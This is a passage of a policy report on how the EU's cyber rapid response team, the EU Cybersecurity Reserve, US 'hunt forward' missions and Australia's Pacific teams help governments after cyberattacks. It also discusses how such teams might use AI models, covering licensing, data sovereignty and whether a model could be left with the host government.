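The October 2025 leaflet lists no mission for that year. When Moldova held a parliamentary election in September 2025, the EU relied on other forms of support. One was a Hybrid Rapid Response Team, a separate body that deals with foreign interference more broadly. It had been in Moldova from 28 April to 9 May, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Final report of the EU Hybrid Rapid Response Team* (2025). Another was help from contractors whom the EU pays in advance. The EU has also extended this scheme to Ukraine, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026).

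The cyber team went abroad again for Armenia's parliamentary election and finished on 10 June 2026. The Latvian ministry called this the largest mission so far but did not say how many experts took part. Latvia alone sent a mix of people, from its civilian incident response institution, CERT.LV, and from a cyber defence battalion of its National Guard. Armenia also received a Hybrid Rapid Response Team, which the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, announced in March, according to Kyiv Post's *EU to Send Hybrid Rapid Response Team to Armenia Ahead of Elections*.

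The list of recipients is short and follows EU foreign policy. Brussels wants closer ties with Moldova and Armenia, which both face Russian pressure. In Mozambique the team tested the networks of the EU's own training mission, so the visit doesn't show that an African government could get the same help for its own networks. A Pacific country could in principle apply as a partner, but none is known to have received a visit.

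### Ukraine, February 2022

Ukraine should have been the case the members had built the team for. At the first meeting of the 2022 rotation, Lithuania's vice minister of national defence, Margiris Abukevičius, had presented the team as a way to support Ukraine. After an attack on Ukrainian government systems, the experts were on standby and needed only a concrete agreement with Kyiv, according to iHLS's *Rapid Cyber Response*. The Dutch prime minister and foreign minister offered the team's help on a visit to Kyiv. *EU sends military cyber force to Moldova* (2023) reports that Ukraine asked for help about a week before the invasion.

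The Council activated the team on 22 February. Jiří Šedivý, chief executive of the European Defence Agency, said the activation marked PESCO's development "from rhetoric to reality". That day the team's members were still working out how many experts to send and with which skills, and officials had not yet decided whether to help on site or remotely, according to C4ISRNET's *European Union cyber defense team deploys to aid Ukraine* (2022). A spokesman for the Dutch defence ministry said one Dutch specialist was ready and could work from the Netherlands or Kyiv, Security Management's *Oekraïne accepteert aanbod voor hulp tegen cyberaanvallen* reported. PESCO later recorded that the team had been ready to leave in less than 24 hours.

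Russia invaded on 24 February. The members kept the team active but postponed its physical deployment because of the "changed situation on the ground", and the Council said it was considering other ways to help.

Accounts of what followed disagree. Later in 2022 the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the team was still activated but not deployed, and that its contacts with the Ukrainian government had not led to any concrete action. In a debate there, a member complained that Ukraine had still not used the offer after months. *EU sends military cyber force to Moldova* reports that the mission continued remotely after the invasion. The Dutch account deserves more weight because the Netherlands belonged to the Council and had an expert on the roster, although remote work could have begun after the government wrote to parliament. The project's own record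 is also ambiguous. The Lithuanian ministry counted Ukraine among the places where the team had proved itself, and PESCO's 2024 leaflet mentions the activation, but the 2025 edition does not.

The six governments took about five days to get from Ukraine's request to activation, which is fairly quick for a joint decision by European governments. But the promise to leave within 24 hours covers only the departure. The offer, the request, the agreement with the host and the choice of specialists all come first, and the team then needs days to learn an unfamiliar network. The standing pool shortened one part of this long process. Members were also still choosing people and skills on the day of activation, so at that stage the pool worked rather like a small clearing house among friendly governments.

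The invasion also showed that whether a travelling team can be sent depends on how dangerous the destination is. Governments will not send computer specialists into a capital under missile attack, and some of these specialists were soldiers from EU countries, whose presence in Kyiv would have had political implications that no one had planned for. A country that expects its worst cyberattack to come during a war should assume that no team will travel there to help.

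Remote help was supposed to cover this case. The memorandum had allowed it since 2020, the Dutch specialist could have worked from home, and part of the team worked remotely for Moldova nine months later. The team seems not to have helped Ukraine remotely, and the reason is not public. A likely explanation is that remote responders need more preparation than visitors do. They need accounts on the victim's network, a secure way to copy logs out, and a local colleague with time to answer questions. A government that sets this up in the first week of a war creates a new way into its systems while an enemy is already trying to break in. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's study recommends including practitioners from both sides in the discussions early and letting them build personal trust, for example through joint teams. Ukraine and the CRRT had had hardly any time for that.

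The team could have done more for Ukraine if it had gone in the autumn of 2021, when a vulnerability assessment would have been a routine visit. After 2022 the members sent it on such visits to Moldova and Armenia, whether or not they had learned this from Ukraine.

### If the toolkit held an AI system

The project's public position on AI is a single sentence about the toolkit, which Asseco and the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence both published. They promise that open technologies, "including enhancements provided by Artificial Intelligence solutions", will keep the toolkit effective and upgradable, but they name no model or task. Since the consortium finished in May 2024, almost two years before Claude Mythos Preview, it probably had in mind software that flags unusual traffic. The Latvian ministry's account of the mission to Armenia does not mention AI.

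Even so, the team does the kind of work that frontier models are now good at. Seven experts who visit for an election can test only some of a government's systems, and a capable model could search for weaknesses in many more overnight. That would also give the experts more time for what a model does badly or shouldn't do alone, such as persuading a ministry to switch off an old server. If the model's testing crashed the voter register a week before polling day, it would cause the kind of disruption the team is there to prevent, so the team would need a test copy of the most sensitive systems or firm limits on what the model may access.

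Someone would have to hold the licence, and the project has no obvious candidate. Experts now bring kits that belong to their own governments, so under the same arrangement each would bring whatever model their agency uses at home. That would be quick, and Poland's national team already has access to OpenAI's tools. But an agency's contract may not cover work inside a foreign ministry, and the quality of the help would depend on which countries sent people. A single licence for the whole team would be fairer but harder to obtain. Lithuania, as permanent coordinator, would be a more practical holder than the Rotating Participant, which changes every year. The developer would then have to approve around twenty people from twelve countries, and do so again whenever the pool changed.

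NATO's research centre in Tallinn set a partial precedent in November 2026, when its Crossed Swords exercise brought AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak into joint training in offensive cyber operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). This suggests that a developer will work with a multinational group if a permanent institution backs it. But an exercise is an easier case, because the networks are simulated and nobody's secrets are at stake. Neither kind of licence would protect the team from another order like Washington's of June 2026.

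Data may be a harder problem than the licence. A vulnerability assessment produces a list of the ways into a government's networks. When Moldova invited experts from eight states, it accepted that eight governments might learn some of what was on that list. If the experts used a model that runs on its developer's servers, a foreign company would also handle this material, along with logs and perhaps personal records, subject to the law of its home country. Moldova's consent to the visit wouldn't automatically cover that. The request and the agreement would have to state which model would be used, where it runs and how long the company may keep the data. The toolkit's cloud component raises a milder version of this problem even without AI.

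An open-weight model on a machine the team carries would avoid most of this problem, since no data would need to leave the building. It would also work where the connection is poor and keep working if Washington changed its policy. Its lag behind frontier models matters less for a ministry with unpatched servers than for a well-defended bank. But the team would have to buy, carry and maintain equipment much heavier than a laptop, and no one has said whether the Cyber4DE design could accommodate it.

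When the experts go home, the host currently keeps their findings and whatever its staff learned by working beside them. A licensed model would leave with the team because its terms cover only the approved users, but the host could keep an open-weight model and use it to go on searching for flaws. So many new flaws are coming to light that a check in October is a poor guide to the same network's security in March, and continued searching would be worth more than another visit two years later. Moldova waited 18 months between its first visit and its second.

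Leaving the model behind also carries risks. An intruder who got hold of it could use it to find weaknesses in government networks, and the team was invited because the host feared that its networks were not secure. The members would also have to decide who updates the model and who is responsible when it breaks something after the experts have left, which their current procedures had no reason to cover. The host's agency would need at least one or two people with the time and authority to act on what the model finds. A two-week visit could be enough to install the model and train them. Without such people, the model would keep producing lists of flaws that nobody fixes, and the next attacker who broke in could use those lists.

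## The EU Cybersecurity Reserve: contractors paid in advance

The experts in the EU's travelling team are government staff with other work to do at home. A public body can instead set up a pre-contracted reserve, in which it buys expert days from private security companies before any attack. The industry calls such a contract a retainer. It settles the price, the legal terms and the firm's credentials early, so a victim doesn't have to deal with them while its files are encrypted. But the public body may pay for days that nobody needs.

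The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025), Regulation 2025/38, applied this idea to the whole EU. It came into force in February 2025 and created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a stock of incident response services from firms the EU has vetted. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it. Albania had to find and hire Microsoft and Mandiant after the 2022 attack, whereas the Reserve is meant to have firms selected and hired in advance.

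### From the national team to the contractor

If the small country whose tax office systems were encrypted were an EU member, the tax office could not call the Reserve itself. The national CSIRT or the government's cyber crisis authority would have to ask, through the country's designated office for such cross-border contacts. The request must describe the damage, the risk of spillover into other countries and the services the country wants. It should also mention any insurance or response contract the tax office already has. The Act also requires the country to show that it is already doing what it can.

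The attack must also be at least "significant", which in EU law means roughly that it could severely disrupt the victim's services, cause it heavy financial losses or do considerable damage to others. An attack that stopped a tax office from accepting returns three weeks before the deadline would probably qualify, and central government is one of the critical sectors the Reserve serves. Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger found in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* that operations against EU targets often stay below the formal threshold of a "large-scale" incident but together strain the whole system. The Reserve's lower threshold covers some of these operations, but a run of minor intrusions at twenty town halls might still not qualify.

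ENISA must answer a request within 48 hours. Neither NATO's clearing house nor the CRRT Council has published such a deadline. When several requests arrive together, ENISA and the Commission rank them by the severity of the incident, the importance of the victim and the risk that the incident will spread. Member states get priority when requests rank equally. The contractor then signs an agreement with the CSIRT, and sometimes with the tax office, that settles who is liable if the work causes damage. The Act sets no deadline for the analysts to start work, and requires only that a firm be able to provide its service "within a short timeframe".

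The contractor's job ends once the basic functions of the system are working again. The EU does not pay for a complete rebuild, which can take months. The country has to report the results and lessons to the Commission, ENISA and the other national CSIRTs within two months of the end of the work.

The same law also offers grants to a member state that sends its own experts to help another, covering costs such as travel and hotels.

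### The money and the firms that may earn it

In August 2025 the Commission agreed to give ENISA €36 million to spend over three years (European Commission, *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025). One ENISA tender offers three contractors at most €18 million over four years to serve nine member states, an average of up to €500,000 per country per year. ENISA set a ceiling of €1.5 million over three years for eligible countries outside the EU. If Moldova and Ukraine shared that equally, each would have €250,000 a year. At an assumed rate of €1,500 a day, that is about 165 expert days, enough for four analysts to work for eight weeks.

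Each firm states in its bid how the EU can convert unused response days into preparedness work, such as exercises or training.

Firms must also pass an "ownership control assessment". According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, this checks whether EU member states or their nationals control a company, directly or indirectly, though the rules also admit owners from certain other countries. heise online's *Call for tenders* reported that an earlier ENISA tender for similar services required both the ownership and the actual economic control of a bidder to be inside the EU.

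The ownership check can delay procurement. In a contract notice, ENISA (2026) estimated that an ordinary procurement takes about eight months and said the whole procedure may have to start again if a bidder turns out to have foreign owners. A retainer therefore gets help to a victim quickly only if the procurement and the check were finished long before the attack.

### How a country outside the EU qualifies

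A non-EU country may ask for help only if it is associated with the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology, and its association agreement contains a clause on the Reserve. The Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, must also have adopted a decision authorising support for that country.

The country can meet the first condition by joining only the part of the programme that pays for the Reserve. It then has three months to tell the Commission about its response teams, their resources and its preparations. Every year the Commission assesses whether the country is keeping to the agreement, whether it has taken adequate steps to prepare for serious attacks, and whether support would fit EU foreign and security policy. If so, the Commission proposes a decision, and the Council should normally act within eight weeks.

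Under the Act, each decision can last up to one year. The Council may renew it, or end it early if the political relationship changes. The Council may also limit the number of days of help for a single request, but the limit must be at least 75 days. Requests from these countries go to the Commission, which must reply "without undue delay" but has no 48-hour deadline.

Moldova went first, signing an amended agreement with the Commission. Its parliament then took up the change, which Moldpres' *Moldova's cybersecurity to be strengthened with EU's support* linked to a 30 percent rise in recorded cyber incidents between 2021 and 2023. The Commission sent the Council its *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2025) on 24 June 2025, and the Council approved it on 14 July for one year. Most of the reasoning in the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1458* (2025)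 concerns Moldova's path to EU membership and Russian attempts to destabilise the country. The decision covers Moldova's preparedness for a serious attack in one sentence, which says the country had taken adequate steps.

That condition is evidently easy to meet. Pup's *How the EU Rewrote its Cyber Diplomacy Playbook in Moldova’s 2025 Elections* notes that a 2024 index by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, placed Moldova a tier below Georgia, which has no such access. The political condition seems to matter more. In July 2026 the Council of the EU replaced the first decision with a second, *Decisión de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1725 del Consejo* (2026), in force for a year from 15 July, the day after the first expired. Neither decision limits how long support for a single request can last.

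Ukraine had to wait until 2026. A draft decision dated 18 May proposed immediate support for up to a year (Pisonero Hernández, *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*). The European Commission announced the Council's approval on 15 June. Natalia Tkachuk, who heads cyber security at Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, told The Record that she expected specialists in forensics, response and recovery, as well as help with modernising systems and improving national response capabilities. This additional help goes beyond what the Act promises for an emergency, so Ukraine would have to get it from prepaid contractor days converted to that use or from other EU funds. Tkachuk also hopes that Ukrainian security firms will one day serve as contractors for the Reserve.

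Ukraine can use the Reserve, but no public document shows that a firm is standing by to help it. ENISA had tried to buy services for Moldova and Ukraine through an urgent procedure without an open competition, citing the Moldovan election and a sudden withdrawal of existing support for Ukraine. The Ukrainian contract was worth an estimated €250,000 over seven months. Four bidders applied, but ENISA closed that part of the tender without choosing any of them and gave no specific reason. The notice went out on 17 June, two days after the announcement that Ukraine could use the Reserve. ENISA had told Agence Europe in May that it would be ready as soon as Ukraine became eligible, and the separate €1.5 million tender may provide the contractors.

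### Known use

ENISA has confirmed only one deployment, to Moldova in September 2025, the month of the country's parliamentary election. ENISA's *Is any non-EU country eligible to receive support* calls it the first deployment there. According to Pup, the Moldovan government had asked for help after the United States halted aid projects, including one to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Pup describes this as the first time the EU sent cyber experts to help a candidate country, but this overlooks the CRRT's earlier missions to Moldova.

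Attackers targeted the websites of the election commission and other public institutions. On election day, a flood of junk traffic led the authorities to block an entire hosting platform, and about 4,000 websites went offline. The contractors' role in the response, their number and their employers are unknown. The deployment also wasn't much of a test of paying in advance. ENISA had justified its urgent purchase by citing this election, so Moldova probably got contractors whom ENISA had hired at short notice for a known date.

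Outsiders cannot tell whether member states have used the Reserve. ENISA told Agence Europe that it could not disclose the services or their users. Countries must write a report after each case, but these reports go to officials, as do the summaries that ENISA and the Commission must provide at least twice a year.

The Reserve has had one large rehearsal. On 10 and 11 June 2026, over 5,000 people took part in Cyber Europe, an exercise that simulated attacks on ports and railways across the continent. According to ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026), the exercise included the agency's procedure for activating the Reserve for the first time, and players had to follow it. ENISA promised reports on the lessons but has not said how long the matching took.

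### A European contractor with an American model

A contractor can adopt AI more easily than a shared team of officials can. A security firm can subscribe to a commercial model, train its staff to use it and change supplier when a better model appears, without a treaty or a decision about which of twelve governments holds the licence.

It could also help the Reserve cope with its worst case, in which attackers hit the same flaw in many countries at once and three contractors serving nine states run short of people. A model that sorts logs overnight would let each analyst handle more victims. ENISA warned in November 2026 that AI is industrialising attacks, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

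The ownership rules concern who controls the contractor. The Act's selection criteria require the contractor's software to be up to date and free of known exploitable flaws, but do not restrict who made it. A European-owned firm that uses an American model could therefore qualify, while the model's American developer, offering the same analysis through a subsidiary in Dublin, would normally fail.

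The law lets ENISA make an exception for a company that is based in the EU but under foreign control. There must be a real risk that European-controlled firms cannot supply the necessary technology, expertise or capacity, and the security risk must be proportionate to the benefit. ENISA has to survey the market at least every two years to check for such shortages. The best AI models look like a strong case for the exception. But ENISA's notice of June 2026 still describes foreign-owned providers as ineligible, so the agency had apparently not used the exception for these contracts.

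Excluding American firms would not remove dependence on the United States if the remaining contractors used American models. The preamble of the Act suggests checking that non-eligible countries cannot control or restrict the results of the work. An order like the one Washington issued in June 2026 could cut off a contractor's model in the middle of an investigation, whoever owned the contractor. Developers of the most capable restricted models also approve each organisation separately, so any access ENISA has to Claude Mythos would not automatically extend to the firms it hires.

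The treatment of the victim's data is as unsettled as it is for the travelling team. Contractors and their subcontractors must protect evidence, findings and reports, but the Act does not specify whether the developer of a model they use counts as a subcontractor. Using an open-weight model would avoid this question in both cases.

Nothing ENISA has published about the tenders addresses any of this. The notice for Ukraine bases 65 percent of the score on quality and 35 percent on price, and does not mention AI. The Act's criteria for contractors don't mention it either, although the Act encourages AI tools for a separate network of monitoring centres. ENISA could help fill the gap by using its power to add selection criteria in cooperation with member states. It could ask bidders which models they use, where these run and what happens if access ends. The EU could also add a rule to its future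 certification scheme for managed security services. Contractors will have two years to comply once the scheme exists, so the rule would reach every firm in the Reserve.

### What the days leave behind

A common objection to retainers is that the customer keeps little of the expertise it pays for. The contractor's analysts learn how the tax office's network fits together, then leave for their next client, and the local CSIRT gets a report. If the same intruders return a year later, the CSIRT may need to call the same firm again.

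After a quiet year, a contractor can use its remaining prepaid days to run an exercise with the CSIRT or train the CSIRT's staff, which leaves the country better able to handle the next attack alone. This matters most for Moldova and Ukraine, because the Act's grants for preparedness work, such as penetration testing, go only to member states. For associated countries, the Reserve is the only source of such help under the Act.

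A country can convert only its unused emergency days to training, so one under constant attack has few to convert, although it needs the practice most. Guaranteeing a small share of days for training would fix this but leave fewer days for emergencies. ENISA has published no figures on converted days, so it isn't possible to say how much they have added to preparedness so far.

The Reserve could also leave equipment behind. Moldova's economy ministry expects support to include equipment and licences as well as expert teams, according to Moldova Live's *Moldova Will Receive Rapid Assistance in Case of Cyberattacks*. The law lets the Commission and ENISA, when buying for the Reserve, act as a wholesaler for associated countries and donate supplies and services to them, even at the request of a single country. On a plain reading, ENISA could buy a year's access to an AI tool that searches for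 flaws, give it to Moldova's CSIRT and use the leftover expert days to teach the staff how to run it. The developer would have to agree to the transfer, and someone would have to pay to renew access after the year ended.

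## One state's specialists inside another's networks

ENISA's contractors work under rules that the EU's members wrote together. In a bilateral deployment, one state invites another's specialists to work inside its networks, and the two governments negotiate the terms themselves, without a vote by other countries or money from a common fund.

The United States sends specialists into other states' networks far more than any other country does. Its armed forces call this "hunt forward" because the teams look for hostile hackers abroad before those hackers reach American networks. The teams help their hosts but also come to learn, as the officers in charge say. Hunt forward is therefore a good test of the idea that help lasts longer when the helper benefits too.

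### How a hunt works

U.S. Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, draws its threat hunters from one unit, the Cyber National Mission Force. Its *Cyber 101* describes their missions as strictly defensive and undertaken only at a partner's request. The EU's team did the same kind of work in Lithuania.

Preparation normally takes months. Embassies and lawyers negotiate which networks the visiting team may search and how, according to The Record's *Ukraine says joint mission with US derailed Moscow’s cyberattacks*. The host country chooses the networks. In 2022 a U.S. team spent three months working on Lithuanian defence and foreign ministry systems (U.S. Cyber Command, *U.S. conducts first Hunt Forward Operation in Lithuania*, 2022). On a second visit in 2023, the Americans again worked on networks that the Lithuanians had chosen and ranked, according to U.S.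 Cyber Command.

The visiting specialists rarely wear uniform, and they must persuade the host to connect the computers they bring to its government's network. BBC's *Inside a US military cyber team's defence of Ukraine* quotes Major General William Hartman, then the unit's commander, calling this "a pretty scary proposition" for a host. The team usually starts with a demonstration, and local staff sometimes sit beside the operators to watch. Some intruders turn up on the first day, but skilled ones often take a week or two to find. On one European mission, an operator noticed someone using a local administrator's account to move suspiciously through the network while the administrator stood right behind him. An intruder had stolen the login, and the discovery helped the team get access to more systems.

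The American teams hand over what they find, and the hosts remove the intruders themselves. The teams use commercial tools so that local staff can keep searching afterwards. This would have helped the small country's tax office in the months before its ransomware attack, but it would have been little use on the day of the attack, when the office needed people to restore its files and had no time to negotiate.

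The visiting specialists go home with samples of hostile software and a better idea of how a particular group of hackers works. They take the samples with the host's approval, according to Nieberg's *‘Hunt Forward’ cyber teams have deployed to 24 countries, including Ukraine*. Cyber Command passes its findings to the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and private companies, and it publishes some of the samples. In 2021, for example, it released eight after Russian hackers had used SolarWinds software to get into the networks of the company's customers. Security firms can build detection for a published sample into their products, so countries that never host a hunt benefit too.

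It is unclear how much the hunters have published. Cyber Command gave a figure of more than 90 samples for 2018 to 2022. SecurityWeek reported that its commander gave the same figure for the 2023 missions, and a Ukrainian official remembers 90 samples from the hunt in his country alone. These may be three separate counts, or people may have been repeating one number.

### More visits, mostly to the same countries

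*Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026), which Cyber Command's current head gave to a Senate committee in April, contains the latest official count. The unit had deployed more than a hundred times to over 30 countries, with more than two dozen missions in 2025. 瀬戸 collected earlier figures from speeches and press releases in *米国サイバー軍の「ハントフォワード作戦（Hunt Forward Operations）」（2018年～2025年）*, written for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies.

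| Period | Missions | Host countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | 3 | 瀬戸 |
| 2020 | 11 | 9 | U.S. Cyber Command |
| 2023 | 22 | 17 | SecurityWeek |
| 2025 | More than two dozen | Not given | Rudd |
| Total to April 2025 | More than 85 | More than 30 | 瀬戸 |
| Total to April 2026 | More than 100 | More than 30 | Rudd |

The yearly number of missions has levelled off, since MeriTalk (2024) had already reported about 25 for 2024. The number of countries has also hardly changed since September 2024, when it stood at 28 after some 60 missions, so most of the 40 or more missions since then must have gone to countries that had already received one. 瀬戸 concludes that the unit has adapted to repeated visits. That makes sense, because a second visit can build on relationships that took months to establish, but it leaves fewer teams for new countries.

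Cyber Command has publicly named only nine hosts: Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Ukraine and Zambia, the only one outside Europe. The official who announced its first hunt in Latin America, in 2023, did not name the country, according to GovCIO Media's *Cyber Command Finishes its First ‘Hunt Forward’ Operation in Latin America*. 瀬戸 writes that American officials look for countries that have suffered serious attacks by hackers linked to China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and for countries close to those rivals.

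American priorities shifted in 2025 and 2026. Rudd told the senators that he had realigned forces to match the new national strategies, which put defence of the American homeland first. He listed hunts among the ways his command supports US operations against drug cartels in Latin America. He also wants allies to carry more of the common burden. None of this has reduced the number of hunts so far, but governments in Eastern Europe or Africa may become a lower priority. Rudd described the whole force as too small for the threat, so the command can't easily add more teams. Hunts are also a small part of its work, and the total in Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) covers missions of every kind.

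### Ukraine, winter 2021 to 2022

Ukraine had hosted American threat hunters since 2018. In October 2021 George Dubynski, a deputy minister for digital transformation, saw Russian hackers changing their nicknames and leaving their usual chat rooms. He went to Washington to ask for a team before any fighting began, and the two sides agreed on the scope of its work in 30 days.

A small party arrived in early December to prepare for a later deployment. The major in charge reported that she needed to stay, and within two weeks she had about 40 people, Cyber Command's largest hunt team until then. They worked with Ukrainian specialists around one table in Kyiv and searched three of the country's major networks, according to the Wilson Center, an American think tank. A few weeks in, they found a wiper, a program that destroys data. It displayed a ransom note, but paying would not have restored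 the files.

In mid-January attackers defaced government websites and used wipers against several agencies. The hunters had been in Ukraine for about six weeks. They did not prevent the attacks, but they helped analyse them as they happened and sent the details to American agencies and companies. The Cyber National Mission Force's *Before the Invasion* (2022) records that the team left days before Russia invaded.

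The Americans had already come and gone by 22 February, when the EU's travelling team was still choosing its specialists. They could start earlier because only two governments had to agree. Neither team was willing to keep people in Kyiv during a war, but the Americans went on helping from a distance, which the EU's team apparently never managed. In July 2022, for instance, the American unit worked with the SBU, Ukraine's security service, to publish newly discovered traces of hostile software. The remote work was probably much easier because the Americans and Ukrainians had already spent more than two months working side by side.

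Ukrainian officials give the mission a good deal of credit. Dubynski said it found 90 samples of hostile software in critical networks, "as far as I can remember". Illia Vitiuk, who headed the SBU's cyber division, told The Record that some Russian attacks succeeded but the hunt had stopped many others. He said the Russians found that much of the software they had planted was gone and began attacking whatever they could reach, including pharmacies and toy shops.

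General Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command at the time, was more modest. He called the American presence "a contributing factor" but would not call it the key reason, according to Demarest (2022), *Advance work in Ukraine blunted Russian cyber advantage, US says*. There are several other explanations for Russia's weak results. Ukraine had been hardening its networks for years. The Record's *British Army general says UK now conducting ‘hunt forward’ operations* reports that Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, a senior British officer, also credited Microsoft's warnings about threats and the transfer of government data from Kyiv to secure servers elsewhere. The Russians may also have spared the power grid because they expected to be running the country within days. One of their biggest attacks did succeed when, hours before the invasion, it crippled an American satellite company that served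 the Ukrainian military.

Most people who have described the mission's effect took part in it or requested it, and neither government has published which networks the team cleaned. The hunt very likely prevented some damage, but nobody outside the two governments can tell how much.

### Australia's civilian teams for the Pacific

In November 2023 Australia announced A$26.2 million for Cyber RAPID (Rapid Assistance for Pacific Incidents and Disasters) teams, which help Pacific island states during a cyber crisis. Reuters' *Australia to form rapid cyber assist teams for Pacific Islands* puts the sum at about US$17 million. According to *Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology*, from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), the department leads the teams, which combine staff from several government agencies with private-sector experts. They deploy only when a Pacific government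 asks.

There was a precedent in Vanuatu, where a ransomware attack crippled many government departments in 2022. The Fiji Times' *Pacific cyber threats* recalls that some officials and hospital workers went back to pen and paper, and that Australian experts flew in to help. This is close to the tax office case but differs from hunting, in which an American team searches for hidden intruders. An Australian team would mostly deal with visible damage.

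Australia's budget for its cyber rapid response teams is modest, at about A$5 million a year if it has to last until 2028, as the country's wider regional programme does. At an assumed A$200,000 per person, that would pay for about 25 specialists, before flights and equipment. Australia is spending another A$16.7 million on long-term resilience in the Pacific, which includes finding hardware and software that their makers no longer support. This second fund may do more good than the first, because without it a team could spend a fortnight restoring a ministry's servers and leave the same obsolete machines in place.

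DFAT's account of the teams lists no deployments, and it doesn't cover who is liable if a visiting expert breaks something or what happens to the data the experts see. Governments often keep such visits quiet at the victim's request, so the teams may have been deployed, but the lack of detail makes it hard to judge whether they work.

Australia also expects the teams to bring it influence in a region where it competes with China. Pat Conroy, the minister for the Pacific, said the teams would "demonstrate that partners in our region can rely on Australia", according to DFAT's *2023-2030 Cyber Security Strategy*.

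### Help that pays the helper

Aid budgets depend on goodwill, and a new government can cut them quickly. Supporters of hunts can argue that hunts are more likely to last, because the helping state has its own reason to return. Hackers who work for a state reuse their tools and methods on many targets, so a malware sample from a ministry in the Balkans can reveal an intruder in Washington.

There is some evidence that hunting on other states' networks helps the US defend its own. In one case, an American operator found malware in a US government agency that hunters had already discovered in a European country. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then an adviser at Cyber Command, called learning on another nation's network "the whole point" of such missions. There is also some evidence that the missions have lasting political support. 瀬戸 finds that they grew steadily under presidents of both parties.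 In 2025, the US government halted projects that included protecting Moldova's critical infrastructure, but the hunters still carried out more than two dozen missions.

The weakness of the argument is that a host gets help according to how much the helper can learn from its intruders, which has little to do with need. The tax office, whose attackers were probably ordinary criminals using common ransomware, has very little to offer compared with a country under attack by Russian military intelligence. Because the visitors come to find a particular adversary, they may also pay less attention to an unpatched server, although it is more likely to cause the host's next crisis. Australia's wish for influence suits small states better in this respect, because a minister who wants to look reliable has a reason to respond to every request for help.

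### Whether the host becomes a source

The Americans openly say that they collect information about attackers from a host's networks, so in one sense the host is a source of intelligence by design. A host has to ask whether they also collect information about the host itself.

A host government has grounds to be suspicious of an American hunt team. Rudd heads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, the main American electronic spying agency. Leaks by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, suggested that the United States spied on its allies as well as its enemies. Hunters, like any outside investigators, also learn where a ministry's network is weak. There is no public evidence that a hunt team has stolen a host's secrets or left itself a way back in. But a host would struggle to detect either, since it invited the team partly because its own staff are less able to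 find hidden intruders.

A separate problem is what the helping state may do afterwards with what it learns. Cyber Command also carries out offensive operations, and Nakasone confirmed that some were against Russia. The United Kingdom began to acknowledge its own hunts in 2023, when Copinger-Symes said that helping partners secure their networks "starts to blur the boundaries between offense and defense". Woollacott (2026), in *UK military 'hunt forces' look to track down cyber criminals*, reports that British teams now work in Europe and Asia, always with the host's agreement, and that their commander says the aim is to protect British military systems.

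RUSI's *Integrating Hunt Forward Operations for Enhanced UK Cyber Campaigning*, a 2026 essay from a British defence think tank, goes further and proposes using hunts as reconnaissance for offensive operations. Because a host's consent to a defensive search doesn't cover this, the essay recommends a formal agreement on which data the British may use to plan attacks, whether they may route operations through systems in the host's territory, and when they must tell the host. Any host would be wise to ask for such terms, even if its visitors have no plans to attack anyone, because the target of an attack routed through the host's systems might trace it there and retaliate against the host.

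### What a small host can refuse

Formally, the host can refuse almost anything. It can decline the visit, limit it to certain networks, require its own staff to be at every screen and keep the mission secret. The host removes any intruders itself, so no one else changes its systems.

In practice, a host state's bargaining power depends on what it can offer and where else it can get help. The hackers the Americans most wanted to study were in Ukraine's networks, and Ukraine got its terms settled in a month. Croatia also had something to trade, and its intelligence chief spoke of having offered the United States a "new 'hunting ground'". A poor country that relies on the helper for its defence or exports may find it awkward to reject a clause in the agreement. Moldova can turn down one offer more easily because it can also turn to the EU's rapid response teams and the EU Cybersecurity Reserve.

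A host needs enough skilled staff to supervise its visitors, because whoever sits beside a foreign analyst has to understand what is on the screen. A national CSIRT with five people can't watch ten visitors and do its normal work, so it would do better to admit fewer or to ask a third country it trusts to send an observer. A host can also keep raw data in the building and release only the malicious files, after its own staff have looked at them.

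### If the visitors brought a model and took it home

If a visiting team searched the host's network with a restricted frontier model, shared the results and took the model home, the developer would have to vet only the visitors. A government that the developer had never assessed, or whose security was too weak to protect the model, would still learn where its intruders were and which flaws to fix. Cyber Command may soon be able to do this. Rudd mentions an AI task force within the hunting unit and pilot projects that already affect operations, but he does not name a model or say whether hunters use one abroad.

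The arrangement solves the helper's problem of trust but makes the host's worse. A host can supervise a visiting analyst by sitting beside them because people search slowly, but a model could go through a ministry's entire log archive in a night, too fast for any observer to follow. The host would need a complete record of the model's commands and a copy of everything that left the network, and it might still lack anyone able to check them. The logs would probably also have to leave the country, as with the EU's team, unless the visitors brought an open-weight model. They would have little reason to take such a model home afterwards.

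If the model discovered a zero-day in widely used software, a full report would give the host a potential weapon, which is the risk the developer was trying to avoid. The visitors might be tempted to keep the flaw secret, especially if their own command also conducts offensive operations. A workable agreement would require them to report the flaw to the software's maker immediately and tell the host how to protect itself until a patch is ready.

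The host would also lose one of the better features of a hunt, which is that its staff can keep using the commercial tools afterwards. Major General Mike Fayers, who commands the British teams, told *The Times* that defenders used to have a few days to fix a vulnerability and now have "double-digit minutes". A visit every year or two can't keep up with that. Regular remote checks could help. The host would send selected logs and get results within hours, but each check would require the same trust in what the helper does with the data.

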